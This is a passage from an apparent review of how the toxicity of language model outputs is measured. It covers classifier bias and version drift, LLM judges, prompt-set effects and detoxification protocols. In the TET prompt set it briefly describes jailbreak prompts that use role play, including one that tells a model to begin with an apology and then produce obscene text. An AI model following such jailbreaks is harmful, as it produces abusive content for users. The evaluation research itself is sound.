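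Scorers also flag harmless text. If $E$, $I$ and $N$ are the numbers of explicit, implicit and harmless outputs, $s_E$ and $s_I$ the shares of toxic outputs that the scorer flags, and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake, then

$$F = s_E E + s_I I + fN, \qquad \text{measured reduction} = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{after}}}{F_{\text{before}}}$$

With $f$ at 5 per cent, there are 40 false alarms before the intervention and 44 afterwards, since there are now more harmless outputs.

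| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs in fact | 200 | 120 | 40% |
| Profanity-focused scorer, no false alarms | 110 | 38 | 65% |
| Balanced scorer, no false alarms | 130 | 82 | 37% |
| Profanity-focused scorer, 5% false alarms | 150 | 82 | 45% |
| Balanced scorer, 5% false alarms | 170 | 126 | 26% |

The profanity-focused scorer's estimate is now closest to the true reduction, but only because its two errors nearly cancel. They would not cancel if the method also removed friendly swearing, which this scorer misclassifies as abuse. False alarms might then fall from 40 to 10, and the measured reduction would be 68 per cent.

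The choice of scorer can change which of two methods looks better. A rival method might cut the implicit cases to 20 and leave the explicit ones unchanged, so that it too removes 40 per cent of the toxic outputs. Without false alarms, the profanity-focused scorer would show a reduction of 15 per cent for the rival and 65 per cent for the original method. The balanced scorer would put the rival slightly ahead, at 43 per cent against 37. Such a reversal is a real risk when two methods learn from different corpora, because methods trained on profanity and on coded hate speech will probably learn to remove different things.

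### What a Perspective score means

Perspective, the classifier used to score RealToxicityPrompts, systematically misses implicit hate speech, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Its developer, Jigsaw, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive people out of the conversation. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for the people who labelled the training data required only one of these two conditions. A rude joke that would drive nobody away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Studies that quote the definition describe something narrower than what the classifier learned.

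*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, avoids Perspective mainly because its score expresses how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. People tend to read the score as an amount of toxicity, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't mean that the insults became milder. Mean toxicity and expected maximum toxicity average these scores, so they are averages of a classifier's confidence.

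Reading the score as a probability requires care, because Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70 per cent of the comments with a score of 0.7 on such a dataset are toxic, which gives odds of 7 to 3. If only 5 per cent of the comments in another collection are toxic, and nothing else differs, the odds fall to $\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95}$, or about 0.12, so only 11 per cent of the comments with that score are toxic.

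Researchers usually use a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often choose this threshold ad hoc, at 0.7 for example, and don't always report it. Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds, but had validated them only for particular corpora and tasks. A better threshold also can't fix a mismatch between the classifier's definition of toxicity and what researchers want to measure. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, researchers compared Perspective with human judgements of political incivility, and no threshold brought the F1 score above 0.33.

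Some problems come from the way researchers feed text to the classifier. In the RealToxicityPrompts protocol, Perspective receives the continuation without the prompt, so it can miss toxicity that depends on the two together. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that says poor people don't deserve to live, which the model completes with "in nice houses". The continuation is harmless by itself but extends the toxic message. The limit of 20 tokens can also cut a word short, turning an innocent word that begins with "ass" into an insult. Perspective also has an undocumented limit and scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so toxicity later in a long output doesn't affect the score.

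The same score can mean different things in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as markedly more toxic than text in other languages. On average, a moderation system based on Perspective would act against four times as many tweets and users if it scored the German tweets rather than their English translations. Perspective can also score text in other languages too low. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

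### The same text, scored again

Changes to the scorer make all these difficulties worse. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, offered no way to call an older version and did not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

One study began by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The dataset's builders had scored it before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 newly counted as toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent, although the study reports 49 per cent. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

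Many of the changes look like improvements. Prompts with words such as "black", "white" and "sex" often lost their toxic label, as did some with foreign names or technical terms like "Bitcoin". The largest increases in toxicity scores were mainly in prompts with slurs. But even when the newer version is better, mixing its scores with old ones makes comparisons unreliable. Researchers commonly kept the published labels for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than rescoring the prompts as well, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because the old "toxic" group contains thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic, and these lead to milder continuations.

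Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that compared 37 language models at the time. Each model continues 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times, and Perspective scores the continuations. HELM's maintainers had added models at different dates without rescoring the earlier ones. When the researchers rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place (first is the least toxic).

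That jump was large partly because the models' shares were close together. The share for text-curie-001 fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent, but this moved it past a dozen other models. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1 per cent. The least toxic models stayed near the top. The rescoring therefore casts more doubt on small differences in rank than on the difference between the most and least toxic models.

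Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore text produced with UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's output during generation. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was unchanged. A competitor who scored a new method with the newer version and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could therefore have claimed a gain of nearly ten percentage points without removing any toxicity. UDDIA's developers had compared it with older methods using scores from a 2021 paper. Those methods' scores also changed on rescoring, but by different amounts. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked more toxic than in the original comparison, and further training on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

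Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated text with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the outputs. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. The announcement offers no help with migration, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026.

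### One labelling scheme in many places

Hartmann and colleagues searched three publication databases to find out how much research had come to depend on Perspective, and identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other classifiers against it, 61 used it to score the output of language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. Most of the papers they excluded after reading the full text had used Jigsaw's datasets without the scoring service, so Jigsaw's labels influence more research than the count suggests.

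Their main objection is circularity. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, the training labels and the evaluation scores come from the same source, and many of the field's most influential resources have the same problem. If Perspective wrongly treats a harmless phrase as toxic, a method that learns from its labels will suppress the phrase and get a better Perspective score for doing so. The experiment can't reveal the mistake because it affects both training and evaluation. High agreement between Perspective and a toxicity benchmark doesn't rule out such mistakes either, because the benchmark's labels often come from the annotation scheme that also produced Perspective's training data.

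The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. It comes from a position paper, which acknowledges that this part rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search.

Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, is only partly independent of it. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so the two classifiers learned from closely related labels. Success under both is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Detoxify's documentation also warns that it tends to rate profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so it is likely to overstate the success of a method that mainly removes swear words.

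One clear advantage of Detoxify is that anyone can download and keep a particular version, so the same text will get the same score in ten years. OpenAI's free moderation service, another candidate, lacks this advantage because the company may change the model behind the name users call.

As a stopgap, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each query because Perspective doesn't report its version. Future researchers can use the collection to see how a new scorer differs from Perspective on the same texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored the output of a new detoxification method.

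### What human raters found after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgement on detoxified text. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested three interventions, alone and in combination. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second, an output filter, generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a BERT classifier labelled safe, or the least toxic if none passed. The third was PPLM, described earlier, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations.

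By the automatic measure, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44 to 1 per cent when all three interventions were combined. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87 to 8 per cent.

For the human evaluation, the researchers prepared 300 continuations for each version of the model, up to 100 tokens long and cut at the end of a sentence. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. They saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity, choosing "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". Because high scores had become too rare for a random sample to contain more than a few, the researchers selected more continuations from the upper half of the scale and weighted the ratings to compensate.

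People's ratings confirmed the overall improvement, as model versions with lower average Perspective scores were generally also rated less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the individual continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective not to be toxic. Many of these false positives mentioned identity terms such as "gay".

This would happen even if the classifier were as accurate on the new text as on the old. In the invented example with 5 per cent false alarms, 40 of the profanity-focused scorer's 150 flags (27 per cent) were wrong before the intervention, and 44 of 82 (54 per cent) were wrong afterwards. Once a method has removed most of the toxicity that a scorer can detect, false alarms make up much of what it still flags, and a further fall in the score may benefit no one.

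The study also allows a rough check of the circularity argument. The table shows how closely the automatic scores' ranking of the outputs matched people's ranking (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The BERT classifier is the one used in the output filter.

| Version of the model | Perspective and people | BERT classifier and people |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filtering of training data, by Perspective | 0.30 | 0.54 |
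| Output filter, by the BERT classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

When the researchers used Perspective to select the training data, its agreement with people fell much more than the BERT classifier's did, as one would expect if the model had been fitted to Perspective's mistakes. However, Perspective's agreement fell almost as much when they filtered with the BERT classifier instead, and it recovered when they applied all the methods at once. Chance may well explain part of this pattern, because the strongest combination left only three continuations in the top quarter of the scale. The table is therefore compatible with circularity but poor evidence for it.

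The BERT classifier wasn't fully independent of Perspective either. Welbl and colleagues chose it to avoid filtering and scoring with the same tool, but they trained it on Civil Comments, which is also a Jigsaw corpus. The human raters worked from Perspective's annotation instructions, with small changes, so a different definition of toxicity can't explain much of their disagreement with Perspective.

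Human ratings are far from a perfect standard, though. Agreement among the raters was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The instructions didn't specify how to treat satire, quotations of toxic text, neutral reports about crime, discriminatory political opinions or rudeness towards hateful groups. An automatic scorer can't agree perfectly with raters who disagree with one another, and resolving these cases differently would have changed the percentages somewhat.

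### Language models as judges

Most classifiers use a fixed set of labels, so a language model that reads a definition and applies it is an attractive replacement. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which companies built to screen the inputs and outputs of other models, take a written policy in the prompt. A researcher could therefore use the DGHS definition for one test and a broader definition for another. Hartmann and colleagues see this as an improvement, but note that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that researchers keep track of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of its models.

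There is decent evidence that general language models agree with people better than the older classifiers do. In the nine-language benchmark of *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, a purpose-built toxicity classifier beat six language models at matching human ratings of rewritten sentences only in Chinese, and did poorly in the other languages. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They tested 120 judges, combining ten recent models with three prompts and four rating scales. On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.16 points away from the human mean, while Perspective's was 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's was 1.03 points too low.

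The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the classifiers' scores from 0–1 to 1–7, although these scores measure how likely a sentence is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. Another language model wrote the sentences, which may differ from real abuse. A small average error can also hide larger errors that cancel out, and 83 per cent of the judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence. Judges with a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they treated zero as neutral. Longer prompts with examples reduced such errors, but the choice of model mattered most.

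*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI, shows more clearly how much the model matters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave eight language models Perspective's definition and the same rules for borderline cases, then compared the models' classifications with the agreed labels of three experienced annotators. Of the 766 posts, 112 were toxic. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the number of flagged posts can be calculated from the two columns before it.

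| Model | Flagged posts that were toxic | Toxic posts that the model flagged | Posts flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 73% | 38% | about 58 (8%) | 0.45 |
| Kimi-K2 | 72% | 68% | about 106 (14%) | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 79% | about 121 (16%) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 89% | about 163 (21%) | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 98% | about 220 (29%) | 0.58 |

With the same posts and written definition, the measured toxicity rate ranges from 8 to 29 per cent depending on the model, so a definition in the prompt doesn't determine a model's threshold for toxicity. The best model did about as well as a person, judging by the kappa between pairs of annotators, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 on posts from polarised communities. This comparison may slightly overstate the model's performance, because Zhang and colleagues chose it as the best of eight on the same sample they used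 to measure it.

Even a classifier with a high kappa may have a systematic bias. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested seven language models on 1.25 million comments from the Civil Comments corpus and found that all of them mistake direct address for toxicity to some extent. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd workers considered harmless, it flagged 12 per cent of those without any "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd worker flagged 6 and 10 per cent, respectively.

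Yue and Vance studied whether online discussions become more toxic as they go on. According to the crowd's labels, they become slightly less toxic, but according to Haiku's, they become more toxic, because people address one another more often deeper in a discussion. The researchers prove that if a scorer flags toxic text more often than harmless text and makes errors at the same rate in all groups of texts, comparing the groups gives the right direction but understates the difference. If the error rates differ between groups, the comparison can show a difference where none exists.

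The same problem can affect a comparison of outputs before and after detoxification. Suppose that all of a model's outputs are harmless, and that half address the reader repeatedly while the other half don't address the reader at all. Given its error rates, Haiku would flag about 32 per cent of them as toxic. If a steering vector made the model more impersonal, so that only a tenth of the outputs addressed the reader, the figure would fall to about 16 per cent. Measured toxicity would roughly halve, although none of the outputs was toxic before the change. Nobody has shown that detoxification methods have this side effect, but it's plausible, since insults in discussion forums often begin with "you" and a method that learns from them could suppress the pronoun along with the abuse.

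The model that agreed more closely with the crowd on individual comments got the trend in toxicity wrong. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, a version of Haiku that gave ratings from 0 to 100 had a higher kappa than Google's Gemma (0.31 against 0.26). Yet Gemma's scores showed the same slight decline in toxicity as the crowd's labels, while Haiku's showed a rise. Readers of a validation study that reported only kappa would have chosen the wrong model for this question.

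### Is one common scorer worth keeping?

Researchers had good reason to keep using Perspective, because a common scorer lets readers compare a new method with earlier ones without repeating their experiments. It also prevents researchers from trying several scorers and reporting the one that favours their method. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still chose Perspective partly for its established credibility and consistency, while acknowledging its biases across languages. Perspective's flaws are also unusually well known because Jigsaw published some of them itself. Hartmann and colleagues caution that the volume of criticism doesn't prove Perspective worse than its closed competitors, and in tests on real-world text it detected hate speech better than the academic models, though still poorly in absolute terms.

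But the argument from comparability works only if the scorer stays the same and its errors affect all methods alike. Perspective changed over time. Any scorer's errors are also likely to affect methods differently when one learned from profanity and another from coded hate speech, as the example at the start shows. Using a frozen version of an open classifier would prevent drift but would not make the errors equal across methods.

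An obvious remedy is to measure the scorer's error rates on some human-labelled text and correct for them. This can make matters worse. In the example with false alarms, the profanity-focused scorer flags 55 per cent of all toxic outputs before the intervention and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The standard correction for the share of toxic outputs is

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.05}{0.55 - 0.05}$$

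Before the intervention, the correction gives (0.150 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.20, which is correct. Afterwards it gives (0.082 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.064, or 64 toxic outputs, but the true number is 120. The corrected reduction is 68 per cent, which is further from the true 40 per cent than the uncorrected 45 per cent. The correction fails because most of the remaining toxicity is implicit, so the scorer now detects far less than 55 per cent of it. Yue and Vance observed the same effect in their data, where the textbook correction more than doubled Haiku's false trend.

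A method that does work is to have people label a random sample of the outputs from before and after the intervention, and to use the automatic scores only to make the estimate more precise. The sample must include outputs that the scorer did not flag. Checking only the flagged outputs would remove the false alarms but leave out the implicit cases that the scorer missed, giving 110 and 38 and the same misleading 65 per cent reduction. Yue and Vance refined this procedure by also using the scores to determine which texts are most worth labelling. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the trend that Haiku had found in more than a million comments.

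Most detoxification studies could afford a thousand human labels. Welbl and colleagues collected at least 900 ratings for each version of their model. A study could reasonably use one frozen, open classifier to compare its results with other work, have people label a sample to test whether toxicity really fell, and publish the generated text so that others can rescore it.

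## How much does the result depend on the test prompts?

Saglam and Kalogerias measured how often GPT-2 Large, before any detoxification, produces at least one toxic continuation of a prompt. With Perspective as the scorer and the same sampling settings throughout, it did so for 64 per cent of the "challenging" prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, 7 per cent of the prompts in AttaQ and 1.4 per cent of those in BOLD. AttaQ consists of questions meant to elicit harmful answers, and BOLD consists of the openings of Wikipedia sentences. A method can look impressive on the challenging prompts and pointless on BOLD simply because the model produces so little toxic text on BOLD to begin with.

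### How researchers choose the prompts

Gehman and colleagues chose the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts using Perspective's scores for the whole sentences the prompts came from, without using any language model's output. For the challenging subset, however, they picked the 1,225 prompts for which each of five models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of a model called CTRL) gave at least one continuation with a score of 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. The innocuous ones often end in an open quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of".

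In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) built a version of ToxiGen for comparison. Each prompt lists seven ToxiGen statements about one of 13 minority groups, and the model responds to the list. The natural response is another statement about the group, which may be hateful without containing any rude words.

Luong and colleagues' own set, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), consists of prompts that people typed into chatbots. From a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models, they took the 6,571 opening prompts whose responses scored above 0.5 on HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. Five open chat models from 2023 then answered these prompts, and Perspective scored the answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. For each of these six attributes, the researchers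 kept the 1,000 prompts with the highest average rank across the models. Removing duplicates left 2,546 prompts.

Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which use role play or elaborate instructions to get round a model's training. Others ask for pornographic writing, and one asks for a sonnet in which a man calls his brother stupid. A high score on TET therefore often means the model complied with a request for obscene text, which isn't quite the same as abusing anyone. The prompts don't have to look toxic, either. For 630 of them, all of Perspective's scores were below 0.3, but Llama 2 7B, which Luong and colleagues considered the safest model, still gave 129 responses with a score above 0.3.

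The same chat models rank in a different order on ToxiGen prompts than on TET prompts. The table gives the average Perspective toxicity score, multiplied by 100. Luong and colleagues sampled the ToxiGen prompts to roughly match TET's toxicity.

| Model | TET | ToxiGen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

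Llama 2 is the least toxic of the four on TET but only the third least toxic on ToxiGen. Its profanity score falls from 15.8 on TET to 2.1 on ToxiGen, while its score for attacks on identity groups rises slightly, from 8.0 to 8.7. Perhaps its developers trained it more thoroughly to decline obscene requests than to avoid generalisations about minorities. The ToxiGen scores are probably all too low, because Perspective is weak at detecting implicit hate speech.

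### Prompts that outlive their models

*TriEval* (2026), which proposes a test procedure that needs fewer resources, objects that RealToxicityPrompts covers only the models of its time. The objection applies more to the challenging subset than to the rest, because only that subset was chosen by how particular models behaved. It contains prompts that made each of five old models fail at least once, so it may include prompts that exploit those models' peculiarities, and it leaves out any that only newer models fail on.

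The five models simply continue text, so they are likely to complete the quotation when given half a sentence with an open quotation mark. A model trained to follow instructions may instead treat the fragment as a message and ask what the user wants. Its low score would then be weak evidence of how it responds to direct requests for abuse.

The challenging prompts can still draw toxic text from newer models that only continue text, though. In Saglam and Kalogerias' tests, 62 per cent of them led Llama 3.1-8B to a toxic continuation, close to the 64 per cent for GPT-2 Large. The figure for Qwen3-4B was 30 per cent. The case against the subset therefore applies mainly to chat models.

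TET suits chat models better, but its prompts were also selected because models failed on them, and the five models used to select them are now old too. The reported results include scores for all five and for larger versions of two of them, and Perspective was used both to select the prompts and to score the results. Those scores are probably higher than they would be on fresh prompts of the same type.

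### The same methods on several prompt sets

Saglam and Kalogerias provide the best evidence on whether prompts change the ranking of methods. They ran the same methods on three prompt sets, using GPT-2 Large and one scorer. Each cell of the table gives the average maximum toxicity over three continuations, followed by the perplexity of the output. Their own method, TIDE, adjusts the prompt's embeddings. RAD and SASA reweight the next-token probabilities with strength β, as does GeDi. DeStein and Toxification Reversal steer activations.

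| Method | Challenging prompts | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591, 4.13 | 0.179, 3.36 | 0.059, 4.80 |
| SASA (β = 100) | 0.579, 4.20 | 0.174, 3.35 | 0.059, 4.81 |
| DExperts | 0.527, 4.18 | 0.165, 3.38 | 0.052, 4.90 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334, 6.63 | 0.110, 4.74 | 0.040, 7.62 |
| GeDi | 0.297, 7.46 | 0.155, 3.54 | 0.051, 4.89 |
| RAD (β = 50) | 0.209, 5.50 | 0.117, 3.51 | 0.035, 4.83 |
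| TIDE | 0.156, 5.53 | 0.108, 3.44 | 0.038, 4.77 |
| RAD (β = 100) | 0.134, 7.21 | 0.089, 3.98 | 0.031, 5.17 |
| DeStein | 0.116, 8.72 | 0.055, 5.77 | 0.020, 7.22 |

DeStein has the lowest toxicity on every set, and SASA and DExperts barely help on any of them. The ranking of the methods in between depends more on the prompts. GeDi beats Toxification Reversal on the challenging prompts but loses to it on AttaQ and BOLD. GeDi reduces toxicity by 50 per cent on the challenging prompts, but by only 13 per cent on AttaQ and 14 per cent on BOLD.

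GeDi raises perplexity by 81 per cent on the challenging prompts but by only 5 and 2 per cent on the other two sets, so it appears to intervene much less when the text is mild. Toxification Reversal raises it by 41 to 61 per cent on all three sets. On each set, the method with the lower toxicity also has the higher perplexity. The change in ranking between sets may therefore reflect how strongly each method intervenes on those prompts, rather than which method is better.

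TIDE and the weaker version of RAD make a fairer comparison, since their perplexities are almost equal throughout. TIDE leads clearly on the challenging prompts, slightly on AttaQ, and not at all on BOLD. Unlike the other methods, it also has the advantage of using Perspective while it works. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the continuations of the challenging prompts with Detoxify, TIDE's lead over RAD shrank from 0.053 to 0.007.

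The ranking of methods also changes with the type of prompt within RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues tested their methods on toxic prompts, on non-toxic prompts and with no prompt. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered the toxicity probability by 73 per cent without a prompt, 52 per cent on non-toxic prompts and 33 per cent on toxic ones. A method that raises the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text came last of five without a prompt, with a toxicity probability of 0.31 against 0.27 for a ban on swear words. It came third on toxic prompts, with 0.80 against 0.81 for the ban, though both gaps are tiny. PPLM and the further training ranked in the top two in all three conditions.

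Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, found large differences in the size of the effect but none in the ranking. Their method, AurA, looks for neurons whose activation separates toxic from non-toxic Wikipedia comments in the Jigsaw corpus, and turns each one down according to how well it separates them:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the classifier experiments. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and one at or below 0.5 keeps all of it. The simpler alternative, here called zeroing, switches off a chosen number of the best-separating neurons. A RoBERTa-based classifier scored the RealToxicityPrompts completions. HONEST uses different prompts and counts completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms, so the HONEST column differs in both prompts and scorer.

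| Model and method | HONEST | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, none | 0.246 | 0.737 | 0.286 |
| Falcon-7B, zeroing | 0.238 | 0.721 | 0.244 |
| Falcon-7B, AurA | 0.153 | 0.522 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.196 | 0.738 | 0.283 |
| Mistral-7B, zeroing | 0.143 | 0.341 | 0.040 |
| Mistral-7B, AurA | 0.166 | 0.486 | 0.088 |

AurA wins on every prompt set with Falcon and loses on every set with Mistral. The ranking of methods depended on the model, but for each of the seven models compared, it was the same on every prompt set. Most models were tested with only two methods, so few other rankings were possible.

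The overall percentage reduction still depends on the share of prompts that are toxic. About a fifth of Suau and colleagues' prompts were toxic, and Falcon's overall score fell from 0.382 to 0.180, a reduction of 53 per cent. If half had been toxic, the same results would have averaged 0.51 before detoxification and 0.30 after, a reduction of 40 per cent.

Two papers from 2026 suggest, but do not establish, that the result depends on the test prompts. Both test CAST, which steers only when the current activations resemble a learned condition, and DSAS, which scales the steering of each token by a classifier's estimate that the text is toxic. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) introduced DSAS and tested it on TET. With Gemma 2 2B, CAST cut the toxicity rate from 18.5 to 14.1 per cent, and DSAS, applied to ordinary difference-of-means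 steering, cut it to 3.5. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) used RealToxicityPrompts. With Gemma-3 4B, both methods cut the rate from 6.5 per cent to between 3.5 and 3.7, and with Qwen-3 1.7B, CAST did better than DSAS (3.6 against 4.1).

DSAS's large lead on TET thus does not appear on RealToxicityPrompts. But the models, the layers at which the methods intervened, and the permitted loss of capability also differed. To tell whether the prompts were responsible, someone would have to run both methods on both prompt sets with the same model.

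### Protocol choices that move the number

Saglam and Kalogerias normally sampled three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely token almost every time. They repeated part of the experiment with the older convention of 25 continuations at temperature 1. On the same challenging prompts, GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity rose from 0.591 to 0.912.

The change also had a large effect on SASA's results. At β = 50 and low temperature, SASA was almost useless, scoring 0.580 against RAD's 0.209. Under the older convention, it slightly beat RAD, with 0.501 against 0.519. The researchers attribute SASA's failure to the low temperature, which gives one token nearly all the probability, so a modest adjustment can't change which token is chosen. Copying SASA's published result into a table of low-temperature results would therefore misrank it badly.

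The choice between mean and maximum toxicity can also reverse a ranking, even between methods with equal perplexity. On the challenging prompts with Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE had a lower average maximum than RAD at β = 75 (0.184 against 0.194), but a higher mean (0.164 against 0.150). The maximum is more suitable for applications where a single bad answer does harm, and the mean for those where overall tone matters.

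Longer outputs are more likely to contain something toxic. If each stretch of 20 tokens had an independent 3 per cent chance of being toxic, a 200-token answer would have a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one toxic stretch. A 20-token limit is reasonable for completing sentences but too short for most chatbot answers.

The result also depends on whether the scorer sees the prompt. Scoring the continuation alone can miss toxicity that depends on the prompt, but scoring the two together can count the prompt's toxicity as the model's. Suppose a method cuts toxic continuations from 60 to 20 on 100 toxic prompts. Scored alone, the continuations show a 67 per cent reduction. If the scorer flags any text that includes a toxic prompt, the count is 100 both before and after. It is better to show the scorer both parts but ask only about what the model added, as Welbl and colleagues did with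 their human raters.

Refusals need to be counted separately from harmless answers. Suppose that a chat model gives 25 toxic replies, 25 refusals and 50 harmless answers to 100 prompts, and that steering changes this to 10 toxic replies, 70 refusals and 20 harmless answers. The toxicity rate falls from 25 to 10 per cent, but it stays at one third among the prompts that the model answers. Steering has made the model refuse more often without making its answers less likely to be toxic. That may be what the developer wanted for requests that deserve a refusal.

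Luong and colleagues score refusals like any other response, so some of ChatGPT 3.5's very low scores on particular jailbreaks (3.2 on one, compared with 58.3 on another) may mostly reflect refusals. Counting refusals by their opening words would be unreliable, because one TET jailbreak instructs the model to begin with a standard apology and then write the obscene text.

Incoherent text usually scores as non-toxic. But when Suau and colleagues zeroed more than about 2,000 neurons in the model MPT-7B, both perplexity and measured toxicity rose.

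### Comparing methods at equal damage

Most methods have a strength setting, so a toxicity figure by itself partly reports where somebody set the dial. Saglam and Kalogerias varied RAD's setting on Llama 3.1-8B with the challenging prompts:

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no intervention) | 0.572 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 3.65 |
| 50 | 0.240 | 4.47 |
| 75 | 0.194 | 5.19 |
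| 100 | 0.167 | 6.07 |
| 300 | 0.098 | 17.03 |
| 500 | 0.078 | 30.02 |

TIDE scored 0.184 on this test, with a perplexity of 5.21. It removes far more toxicity than RAD at β = 10 and much less than RAD at β = 500. At β = 75, where RAD's perplexity is nearly the same as TIDE's, the two methods remove almost the same amount. Only this last comparison is of much use for judging the methods.

Researchers can plot toxicity against perplexity for a range of detoxification strengths, or set limits in advance on how much the model may degrade. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do both. They allow perplexity to rise by at most 5 per cent and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to fall by at most 3 per cent. They then report the lowest toxicity on TET that each method reaches within these limits. The same limits apply to every method, but the strength is tuned on the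 test prompts, and the best strength for TET may not be the best for other prompts.

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, used TET to test LocUS on instruction-tuned models. This steering method acts only on selected parts of the model and on directions linked to chosen words. On Mistral-7B, it clearly outperformed difference-of-means steering, reducing toxicity to 0.020 against 0.060, with a perplexity of 8.2 for both. On Llama-8B, toxicity was 0.020 with LocUS and 0.028 with difference-of-means steering, but perplexity was 14.3 with LocUS, against 11.2 with the simpler method and 9.4 for the unsteered model. Difference-of-means steering might have reached the same toxicity as LocUS at a higher strength.

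MMLU would not have revealed this damage, since Llama's accuracy was 0.681 before steering and 0.682 with LocUS. A damaged model can choose among given answers much more easily than it can write fluent text. Fereidouni and colleagues replace accuracy with the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is sensitive to smaller changes.

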